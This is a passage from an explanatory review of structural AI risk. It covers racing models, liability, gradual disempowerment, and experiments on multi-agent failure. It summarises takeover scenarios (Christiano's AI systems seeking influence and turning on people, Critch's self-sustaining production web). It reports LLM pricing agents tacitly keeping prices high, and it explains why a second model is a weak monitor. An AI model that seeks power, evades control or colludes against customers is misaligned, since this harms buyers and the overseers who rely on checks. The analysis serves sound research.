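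Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. Full evidence of normalized deviance exists only after the disaster, so they can show that conditions at AI companies are consistent with it but cannot prove it. When a company revises its safety policy or a safety researcher resigns, that may be a sign of decay or of an organization learning under difficult conditions. It is also often unclear what counts as an anomaly in AI, whereas engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring. AI companies talk about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough, but they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. Finally, the paper treats companies and states as if they were much the same.

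One proposed way to tell decay from learning is to look at what prompts a company to change its safety policies. The policies would be expected to change in response to new safety information if the company is learning, and to loosen in response to a rival's actions if it is normalizing deviance. Published policies are dated, so someone could check this without waiting for a disaster.

### Five questions to ask of an incident

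Asking the same questions about every incident helps to compare the organizational framework with the actor-based one. The five questions below are original to this reference.

1. Did someone inside know of the hazard beforehand?
2. Did a deadline, rival or cost shape the decision that removed a safeguard?
3. Did several failures combine, none of them enough alone?
4. Did a person intend the harm?
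5. Did a system act against its operators' wishes, and if so, was it pursuing the task they had assigned or an aim of its own?

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Organizational framework | Yes to questions 1, 2 and 3 |
| Misuse | Yes to question 4 |
| Rogue AI | Yes to question 5, with an aim of its own |

More than one explanation can fit the same case. For example, if a swindler uses a tool that its maker released in a hurry despite warnings, the answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 are all yes.

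Question 1 distinguishes between the accident theories. A yes favours Turner and Vaughan, while a no is closer to Perrow's theory if several failures combined. To guard against hindsight, a yes should require a recorded warning from before the event that named the hazard, not just a general worry that AI might go wrong. For Question 2, the evidence has to connect the pressure to a particular decision about a safeguard, because nearly every company has deadlines and rivals.

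Question 3 is the easiest to answer too generously, because one can divide almost any event into several failures. A failure counts only if the harm would not have happened without it. The *Challenger* disaster required the cold, the weak seals and the decision to launch, so the answer to question 3 is yes, as it is for questions 1 and 2. For Three Mile Island, the answer is clearly yes only for question 3. The answer to question 1 depends on whether unreported anomalies count as knowledge of the hazard, and Barkett and colleagues point to informal habits in the control room, not to a deadline.

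The distinction in question 5 matters because a system can do something its operators would have forbidden while still working on the job they gave it. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in an early public database and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. The AI itself could be regarded as malicious in only two of those. In one, the computer-controlled opponents in a video game exploited a bug to overpower human players. In the other, Wikipedia editing bots kept undoing one another's changes. The programs in both cases were pursuing goals that people had given them, so neither case would count as rogue AI.

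Some incidents leave too little evidence to answer every question, and official reports can mislead. Perrow describes a dissertation by Leo Tasca on four shipping collisions in which government investigators left out the facts that would have made the shipowners liable. Courts later uncovered those facts. When an investigator had no access to a company's internal messages, the right answer to questions 1 and 2 is "unknown", because counting it as a "no" would favour the organizations that disclose the least.

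## Arguments from theory about competition and delegation

Most accounts of organizational accidents mention pressure from deadlines and rivals, but usually as background. Theorists of AI risk have tried to explain this pressure and why it can persist when every company involved would prefer less of it. A separate argument, about gradual disempowerment, concerns the decisions that people hand over to AI systems that work well. Both arguments rest mostly on premises, with little data behind them, so their conclusions depend heavily on which premises hold.

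### Racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of competitive pressure, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s, its own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

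A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum skill level, µ, is high, teams differ so much in skill that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins. When µ is close to zero, skill hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

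Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams, the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain per unit of safety cut (se/µ) equals the loss (1/n). This gives s = µ/(en), or total safety if the formula exceeds 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the precautions, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to face the extra risk from its own cuts.

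If everyone's capability is public, only the top two teams matter. A leader that is ahead by ∆ can keep its lead with a safety level of up to ∆/e. If it took more precautions, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop its own and overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster. In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risk.

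With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. So does giving teams more information, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. But when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, extra teams lower the risk. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to about 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take big risks and the best of five is unlikely to be weak. Public information can also be safer than private information if enmity is low and skill counts for little.

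Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to the first row of the table, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers publish test scores with each new model, which puts them nearer the last row. The paper suggests mergers, joint projects, shared discoveries and trust between rivals, along with research into approaches where rushing brings little advantage. Keeping capabilities secret would also help in the model, but secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

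If the race lasts for some time, each team can reach the equilibrium through small cuts to safety, each made in response to a rival's. To an outsider, this would look much like the normalization of deviance, except that the teams in the model know exactly what they are giving up.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that every precaution slows a team down. Leveson and colleagues' work on NASA suggests that hurrying may save very little time. The model also has a single prize, one choice for each team, and no customers or regulators. It fits a race for a decisive lead better than a market in which several firms sell similar products for years.

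### Two firms and a change of rule

An invented example fits the ordinary market better. Two firms sell competing AI products, and each either tests its product or skips the tests to save time. They share a market worth 100. If both test or both skip, each gets 50. If only one skips, it gets 80 and its rival gets 20. A firm has a 10 per cent chance of an accident if it tests and a 30 per cent chance if it skips. An accident costs the firm 50 and people outside it 200.

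If both firms test, each expects 50 − (0.1 × 50) = 45. If only one skips testing, it expects 80 − (0.3 × 50) = 65, and its rival expects 20 − 5 = 15. If both skip, each expects 50 − 15 = 35. Each firm expects more from skipping whatever the other does, so both skip, and each expects 10 less than if both had tested.

Now suppose the law makes a firm pay for outsiders' losses as well, so that an accident costs it 250.

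| Rule | Both test | Only one skips | Both skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms bear only their own losses | 45 each | 65 for the skipper, 15 for the tester | 35 each |
| Firms also pay outsiders' losses | 25 each | 5 for the skipper, −5 for the tester | −25 each |

Testing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both test. The people running the firms are no more cautious than before.

Putting a more careful person in charge of one firm protects outsiders less than changing the rule does. If one firm's new chief executive insists on testing under the old rule while its rival still skips it, the careful firm's expected profit falls from 35 to 15. Outsiders' expected losses fall from 120 to 80, compared with 40 under the new rule. If accidents become more likely in proportion to sales, outsiders' losses fall only to 104, because the careless firm now has 80 per cent of the customers.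 This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by a structural risk.

The rule can get firms to test without making them pay for all the harm they cause. Skipping the tests brings a firm 30 more in sales but makes an accident 20 percentage points more likely, so a firm will test if an accident costs it more than 150. It already bears 50 per accident, so it must expect to pay more than 100 in damages, which is half of what outsiders lose. But if courts award full damages and victims can prove what caused their loss in only four out of ten cases, a firm expects to pay only 80 per accident, and both firms go back to skipping the tests.

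In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list American industries that went through races to the bottom on safety, including garment making, meatpacking, steamboats and mining. Companies in these industries could leave the cost of accidents to other people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the races ended once regulation made companies bear that cost, and they expect AI to follow the same pattern, one sector at a time.

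Their modern example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, the company with the most cautious reputation, has done best. They think its caution helped it succeed, and part of their evidence is that its rival Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Because a regulator penalised the carelessness in that case, it supports rules more than it supports leaving safety to the market.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a case where this has not worked. Social media companies compete to make their feeds rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators have been slow to act. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the product, but researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms have done. This resembles the situation in the two-firm example where victims can rarely prove the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble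 social media.

No court can impose such a rule on countries, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race to deploy unsafe AI, because most accidents would harm the country that allowed them. They point out that nuclear weapons started an arms race but nuclear power did not. However, their analysis leaves out military AI, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and later Shah and colleagues, thought competitive pressure was especially dangerous in the military.

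Liability would also help less in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. The competing teams already consider a disaster at least as bad as any other outcome, and they risk one because they dread a rival's success. A fine would deter them only if they expected a court could collect it after the disaster. Reducing enmity between the teams therefore looks more promising than increasing their liability for accidents.

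### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if regulators get the rules right, accidents stay rare, and AI systems do what their owners ask. Krueger, a co-author, had criticized the dichotomy between accident and misuse two years earlier.

These arguments start from the question of why economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want. Part of the reason is that people control them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other part is that none of these institutions can run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. An employer has to offer terms that workers will accept. A government funded by taxes needs a population that earns an income, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. An idea needs people to repeat it, so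 one that ruins everybody who believes it tends not to last.

AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. The argument assumes that AI can eventually do nearly all work and thinking more cheaply than people, including any new tasks. People could then be pushed out of the economy without any employer wanting that, because a firm that keeps its staff while its rivals automate has higher costs and loses business, much as the firm that tested alone lost sales.

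Both forms of influence then weaken together. Workers who are not needed cannot bargain by threatening to leave, and people without wages have little to spend, so their choices as consumers have less effect. They can still vote, but the government they vote for no longer depends on their work or their taxes. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. For instance, a website paid by the click has a reason to provoke its readers, and an AI that tailors its provocations to each reader would do this better.

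None of this would be so serious if people could use one institution to correct another. Voters can have the state regulate companies, and a free press can expose the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these corrections fail if all the institutions drift in the same direction, because each affects the rest:

- In the economy, AI-run firms increasingly produce for one another, and their owners can spend the proceeds on influencing politics and the media.
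- In culture, AI systems produce and select more of what people see, which affects what people buy and which policies they will accept.
- The state comes to rely on revenue from AI, and on AI officials and police. It has less reason to restrain the companies that supply them and less to fear from a strike or a revolt.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have hardly any say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs. On this account, either could be an existential catastrophe if it is permanent, because humanity would have lost control of its future even if everyone were still alive.

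The argument does not depend on misuse or a rogue AI. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, also describes the danger as one that could remain even if developers prevented AI systems from seeking power. This makes it an unusually pure case of structural risk. The argument is also hard to check, since no single event would confirm it.

### Three related scenarios

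Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar decline in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argues that AI systems learn by trial and error to improve whatever people can measure, which is often a poor stand-in for what people want. A police force can reduce reported crime without preventing much crime, and an adviser can increase a client's wealth on paper without giving the client more control over anything. In his account, people at first notice the gap and fix the measures. As the systems become more complicated, the fixes also rely on AI trained to improve something measurable, and people gradually stop steering the result by their own judgement.

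Only the first half of Christiano's essay describes gradual disempowerment. The second half describes a rogue AI scenario, in which some systems learn to seek influence for themselves and eventually turn on people during a crisis. Both scenarios begin the same way, so people who have handed over most of their decisions to AI might not know until late which one they are in.

Andrew Critch's argument centres on competition between companies. In a scenario that he and Stuart Russell included in a 2023 paper, firms adopt AI tools that recommend more profitable decisions, then let the tools make the decisions. Fully automated firms can negotiate and trade faster, so they do more business with each other and less with firms that still have human managers, forming what Critch calls a production web. By the time people are sure that the web's goals conflict with their survival, it is too well defended,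 and too closely tied to their basic needs, for them to stop it. It then uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch's scenario is more specific and more extreme than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It requires automated firms to be able to supply each other with everything they need, including energy, materials and protection. If the firms depend on people for anything they need, those people can still stop them. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires less, because it can hold even if people go on living comfortably.

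The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from accumulative ones, in which many lesser harms weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarizes Kasirzadeh's main scenario as one in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights slowly converge and end in irreversible collapse.

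Some of the harms in Kasirzadeh's account are misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that her account relies largely on people such as cyberattackers, while their own worry about systemic harm is "simply about the current path of capitalism". Her scenario also ends with society breaking down, whereas a society that has disempowered its people could be orderly and productive. Making institutions more resilient would therefore help with her scenario but might do little about gradual disempowerment, which can happen while institutions are working very well.

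### Will AI remove the need for people?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, at least as far ahead as they think it is worth predicting. They expect people and institutions to have time to adapt, because a new technology changes the economy only as fast as organizations can reorganize around it. Electricity had done little for productivity nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines and change how they trained and managed workers.

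They see the same slowness in AI adoption. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The survey was done before companies made much use of AI agents, so it is a weak guide to the current pace. The argument about reorganization is stronger, since it doesn't depend on how good the technology is.

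Slow adoption counts against scenarios that happen quickly, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, and their argument allows for it to take decades. The extra time would help only if people used it to protect their influence.

The more direct disagreement is about work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when a task is automated, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. They predict that more jobs will consist of supervising AI and specifying what it should do, just as factory work shifted from manual labour towards watching and adjusting machines. If they are right, institutions will still need people, and the argument for gradual disempowerment fails at an early step.

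Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in jobs supervising AI, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. This is a good reason to expect companies to supervise unreliable AI, but it doesn't apply once the AI has become reliable, and gradual disempowerment mostly concerns AI that works. Some of the supervision could also be automated. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of promising methods includes language models that judge whether an action is safe and simple AI systems that oversee more capable ones.

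They concede that if a person must approve every decision, the person usually becomes a rubber stamp or the whole arrangement loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and reversible actions. These measures may well prevent accidents, but it is less clear whether they preserve people's bargaining power, since an audit team can be very small.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving beyond the world their essay describes, and they say they do not know what comes after it. Their objection is therefore strongest for the coming decades, while the claim about permanent disempowerment concerns a longer period.

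### Will people let it happen?

Jedlička, writing in August 2026, accepts that AI might displace people on a large scale but objects that the gradual scenarios leave out anyone interpreting what is happening, organizing against it and changing its course. In his reading, the mechanisms in these scenarios produce feedback in only one direction, with each harm making the next more likely. He thinks this makes society look like a passive spectator, which it has rarely been when technology threatened people's livelihoods.

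His historical examples include the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance today in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than weavers did. People may also resist because they feel AI is taking away their freedom to choose.

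Jedlička thinks a widespread belief that AI is about to transform everything could set off a political upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. He calls this a "social singularity". He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict deployment if it wants to. He therefore thinks a single, global and permanent loss of influence is unlikely.

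Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accept that people may notice what is happening, but doubt that noticing is enough, because people act together through markets, parties, the media and the state, the same institutions they would be losing control of. A group that holds back is also at a disadvantage if others do not. Christiano's essay, which Jedlička does not examine at length, allows for more resistance than the critique suggests. It describes popular movements for reform that achieve little because nobody understands the system well enough to direct them, and states that deliberately slow down and then fall behind.

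The writers could stop production only because the studios needed scripts, so their example does not extend to people whose work nobody needs. The Luddites had less leverage, and Jedlička acknowledges that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. Resistance is likely to work best early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who are resisting. But early on, the losses are small and the benefits of AI are easy to see, so fewer people have a reason to join.

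Some of the mechanisms Jedlička describes favour the scenarios he criticizes. He describes how early choices about technology become hard to reverse, as when an 1846 law settled which railway gauge Britain would use. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose incomes depend on AI and who defend it politically. Both would help make a loss of human influence permanent. He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

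His critique does make a smooth, worldwide decline look improbable. It gives less reason to think that people would win the conflicts he predicts.

### Can people take decisions back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, treats dependence on AI as disempowerment only when people have permanently lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. It uses H, a number from 0 to 1, for how much influence people have at a given time, and Q for the probability that they keep it or regain it. Nobody has a way to measure either quantity. A low H describes a bad situation, but a claim of permanent disempowerment also requires an explanation of why people can no longer regain influence. A long period without recovery is not enough to prove that they can't.

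A hypothetical benefits agency shows the difference between depending on AI and being trapped by it. The agency lets AI decide all its claims. In the first year, the clerks who used to decide them still work there, and the agency could return to the old system within a week. Ten years later, the clerks have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and the rules exist only in the software. The minister still has the same legal power to switch the system off, but using it would leave millions of people without an income. If the agency had kept a trained team and practised running without the AI, it would rely on the AI just as much day to day but be far less trapped.

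Governments can act on the same distinction by requiring fallback systems that do not share the AI's weaknesses, keeping people in practice, and rehearsing the changeover. These measures cost money every year and have no visible benefit until someone needs them, so they are obvious targets for cuts under production pressure. A company that pays for them also competes with others that don't.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to explain how people might lose the ability to take back control from AI systems. In Sahoo's account, governments spend their money and attention on visible crises, so experts in long-term problems leave or move to emergency work. Eventually too few remain to challenge what AI systems recommend, and rebuilding that expertise would mean diverting money from the crises. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity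 falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal rights to contest decisions. These figures aren't based on observing any government, so they are weak evidence about real timescales. The loss of expertise is more believable than the point of no return, because organizations do lose skills they stop using but have also rebuilt them when the need was great enough.

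*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* responds cautiously to the claim that institutions will adapt. Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed standards after early failures, which shows that institutions can learn, but not that they will learn fast enough in a given case. Those industries also learned largely from accidents, and a gradual loss of influence may not produce any to investigate.

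These arguments depend most on the premise that people's legal and political rights will lose their force once institutions no longer need those people. If the rights keep their force, people who have lost their jobs can still vote to tax AI companies, fund fallback systems and take back decisions delegated to AI, so the loss of economic leverage would be serious but reversible. But if the rights depend on that leverage, elections, protests and regulation will all weaken at about the same time, and so will the usual reasons for expecting society to adapt.

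Existing evidence is mixed. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. But they vote alongside younger relatives who do work, and most workers expect to retire. Governments that rely on oil revenue are a closer comparison because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Many give those citizens little say. Norway was already a democracy when it found its oil, and it has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they are already in place. Even so, every oil state has needed human police, soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. AI could eventually take over those jobs too, and no country has yet had to protect its citizens' rights without people in those jobs who could refuse.

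## Experiments on interacting AI agents and on delegation

Claims about races and gradual disempowerment cover decades and whole societies, so nobody can test them directly. Researchers can test smaller parts of them, such as whether two AI systems that sell in the same market will keep prices high, or whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating. They can also rerun a situation many times, changing one detail at a time, which accident investigators cannot do.

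### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but hinder each other. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents that should compete, such as sellers in a market, cooperate instead.

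The classification leaves out risks that a single AI system could pose in much the same way. It includes risks that can arise even when no system is misaligned. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This serves the user well, but if everyone had such an assistant, hardly anyone could get a table.

They identify seven risk factors behind these failures. Agents may know different things, or be unable to trust one another's promises. Errors can spread through a network, and systems that react to one another can start a feedback spiral, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash of 2010. Competition can favour aggressive or deceptive agents. A group of agents may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has, and a group also gives attackers more ways in. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* later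 generalized many of these risks, but relied on invented scenarios about a power grid and a welfare system rather than experiments.

### Clashing rules, garbled news and empty lakes

To test miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to act as drivers. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as is the convention in America, and the other to pull over to the left, which the paper gives as the Indian convention. Another model described pictures of the road to both drivers, which then chose what to do. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40.

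The result is unsurprising because the cars were trained on different conventions, but it shows why testing one car at a time is not enough. Either convention works if everyone follows it. With two cars, retraining either one would solve the problem, so the risk is not structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. On a road with cars from a dozen makers, a maker that switched conventions would mostly change which other cars its own clashed with. Carmakers know which side to use in each country, so the danger is greater for conventions that nobody has written down.

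A second test passed news articles along a chain of models. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. It got about 96 per cent right at the start and less than 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was even, each rewrite removed only about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking a single rewrite might well accept.

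A wrong answer may mean that a rewrite dropped a fact rather than invented one, and a joke rewrite has some reason to drop facts. The test also has no comparison with human writers, who garble messages too. It supports the modest claim that small errors add up along a chain of rewrites even when nobody wants to mislead.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which AI agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all take too much. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models without telling the agents to be greedy. Even with the best models, the resource survived in only 54 per cent of cases.

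How much agents cooperate depends heavily on which model runs them. Vallinder and Hughes, whose work the same report describes, had agents play a cooperation game over several generations, in which later agents could inherit strategies that had done well. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. With GPT-4 the rate started around 70 per cent and fell, and with Google's Gemini it was often below 60 per cent. These are old models, so the ranking is probably out of date, but all three played under the same rules, so the rules alone did not determine how much the agents cooperated.

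### How simple programs learn to keep prices high

Collusion has the longest experimental record. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so sellers who keep prices high by watching one another, without such an agreement, are hard to prosecute. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) asked whether pricing programs would learn this tacit collusion by themselves.

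In the simulated market, two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. Both firms set their prices simultaneously each period, and each customer buys from one firm or neither. If the firms care only about the current period, both charge about 1.47, which is the competitive price, or Nash equilibrium. An owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price.

Each firm's program keeps a table. There is a row for every pair of prices that the firms could have charged in the previous period and a column for each of the 15 prices the program can charge now, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells. A cell holds the program's estimate of how much profit it will make in the long run by charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates one cell:

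new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ (0.95 in the main version) sets how much future profit counts. The program chooses prices at random at first, then gradually experiments less and chooses the price with the highest estimate more often. This method, Q-learning, contains no instruction to cooperate, and the programs can communicate only through prices.

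High prices can last because a price cut may cost a firm more than it earns. When both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.92, each makes a profit of 33.8 per period for every 100 potential customers. A firm that cuts its price to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92 makes 41.0, a gain of 7.2. If the rival responds and both charge the competitive price for one period before returning to 1.92, each makes 22.3 in that period, which is 11.5 less than at the monopoly price. A pricing program that encounters such responses while experimenting will lower its estimate of the profit from cutting its price.

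In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the programs' average profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. After a firm cut its price, its rival punished it for a limited time, and then prices gradually rose again. Collusion persisted with three or four firms but was weaker. Profits stayed close to the competitive level when the programs could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a rival. The same happened when they gave little weight to future profits. Lowering the discount factor δ to 0.35 cut the extra profit from over 80 per cent of the gap between the two levels to 16 per cent. These tests of memory and discounting are the best evidence that the programs had learned a strategy.

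Other economists dispute this reading. Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, showed that programs can also end up with high prices because they stop experimenting too early and never discover that cutting prices would raise their profits. Customers pay the same either way, but high prices set by mistake are less likely to last in a real market, because a better program can easily exploit the one charging them.

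The programs' slow learning is a bigger obstacle. With middling settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which would take 97 years if they changed prices once an hour. But Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier.

### Pricing agents that run on language models

A language model is already trained, so it avoids that delay. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices in the same two-firm market. In each period the model received its cost, the prices, sales and profits of the last 100 periods, and its own notes from the previous period. It wrote its reasoning and new notes, then chose a price. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They did not mention price wars or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a computer.

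Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions, for 300 periods each time. In one instruction, they repeated that the agent should protect profitability. In the other, they pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both. They averaged about 1.69 with the second instruction and were higher with the first, which led to nearly the full monopoly profit. When asked, agents with either instruction always agreed that undercutting sells more, so the difference in prices was not due to a difference in knowledge.

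The agents' notes suggested that they wanted to avoid price wars. To find out whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. So the written plans influence the price, but the effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

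Punishment for price cuts also seems weaker than among the Q-learning programs. When a rival's price fell by 0.10, an agent with the profit-focused instruction charged only about 0.01 less in the next period. The reaction to a large cut may be stronger, because that figure averages over ordinary price movements. Still, when Fish and colleagues had agents with the two different instructions compete, the one with the lower price earned more. These agents appear to keep prices high partly through shared caution, with little threat of punishment.

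In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profit-focused instruction and GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was still well above the competitive level, at 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Average profit was about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Firms in a real market might buy pricing tools from different suppliers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with four firms and four cheap models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, each set to do as little reasoning as possible. Each combination of models was run 20 times, and each run lasted 200 periods. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

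| Models setting the four prices | Average price | Extra profit, as a share of the gap between competition and monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Firms in the GPT markets earned less than competitive profits because prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00 from the first period, and each firm made less than half of the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Buyers and sellers both lost, so "collusion" is a poor description of the outcome.

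Lee's results suggest that a variety of models may not be enough to protect competition. Prices were close to competitive with one of each model, but sellers earned more with a mix of Gemini and Claude than with either model alone. Overall, sellers in mixed markets earned slightly less than those in uniform ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Prices seem to depend heavily on habits of the models that have little to do with the market. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price, and the point at which they stopped cutting prices largely determined what customers paid.

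Gemini, which raised prices, earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when it shared a market with them, because they charged slightly less. A regulator who punished the firm that raised prices would therefore miss the firms that gained most. A seller would also benefit from switching to a model that undercuts, and if many sellers did so, prices might fall. The experiments hold each firm's model fixed, so they cannot show whether this would happen. Lee also did not replace just one of four identical agents, which would have been the most direct way to apply the one-agent test.

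Human sellers collude too, so high prices alone do not show that AI makes collusion worse. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared self-learning programs with human sellers in the same market. With two firms, prices stayed level or rose as programs replaced people. With three firms, the programs weakened competition if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. The harm therefore depends on how many firms adopt the software, which no single firm controls.

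This can happen even when the seller is honest. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it will collude, is told that it will not, and in good faith lets it set prices. ChatGPT gave that assurance when they asked it in October 2024. If many merchants do the same, customers can end up paying collusive prices even though no one has agreed to collude. Each agent is pursuing profit as instructed, so this is neither misuse nor rogue AI.

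### Why a second model is a weak check

A company that worries about an AI system's mistakes may ask another system to check its work, but that helps only if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined several hundred language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

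On one set of questions, given to 71 models, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Matches were more common between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. So as models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes are the same.

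To see how this affects a check, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with one right and three wrong options, and gets 100 wrong. A second model, also wrong 10 per cent of the time, answers the same questions, and a person reviews every disagreement. An error goes unnoticed only if both models pick the same wrong option.

- If the models' errors are unrelated, the second model is wrong on 10 of those 100 questions and matches the first on a third of them. About 3 errors slip through.
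- If both models find the same questions hard, the second might be wrong on 60 of the 100. With matching answers 60 per cent of the time, 36 errors slip through.

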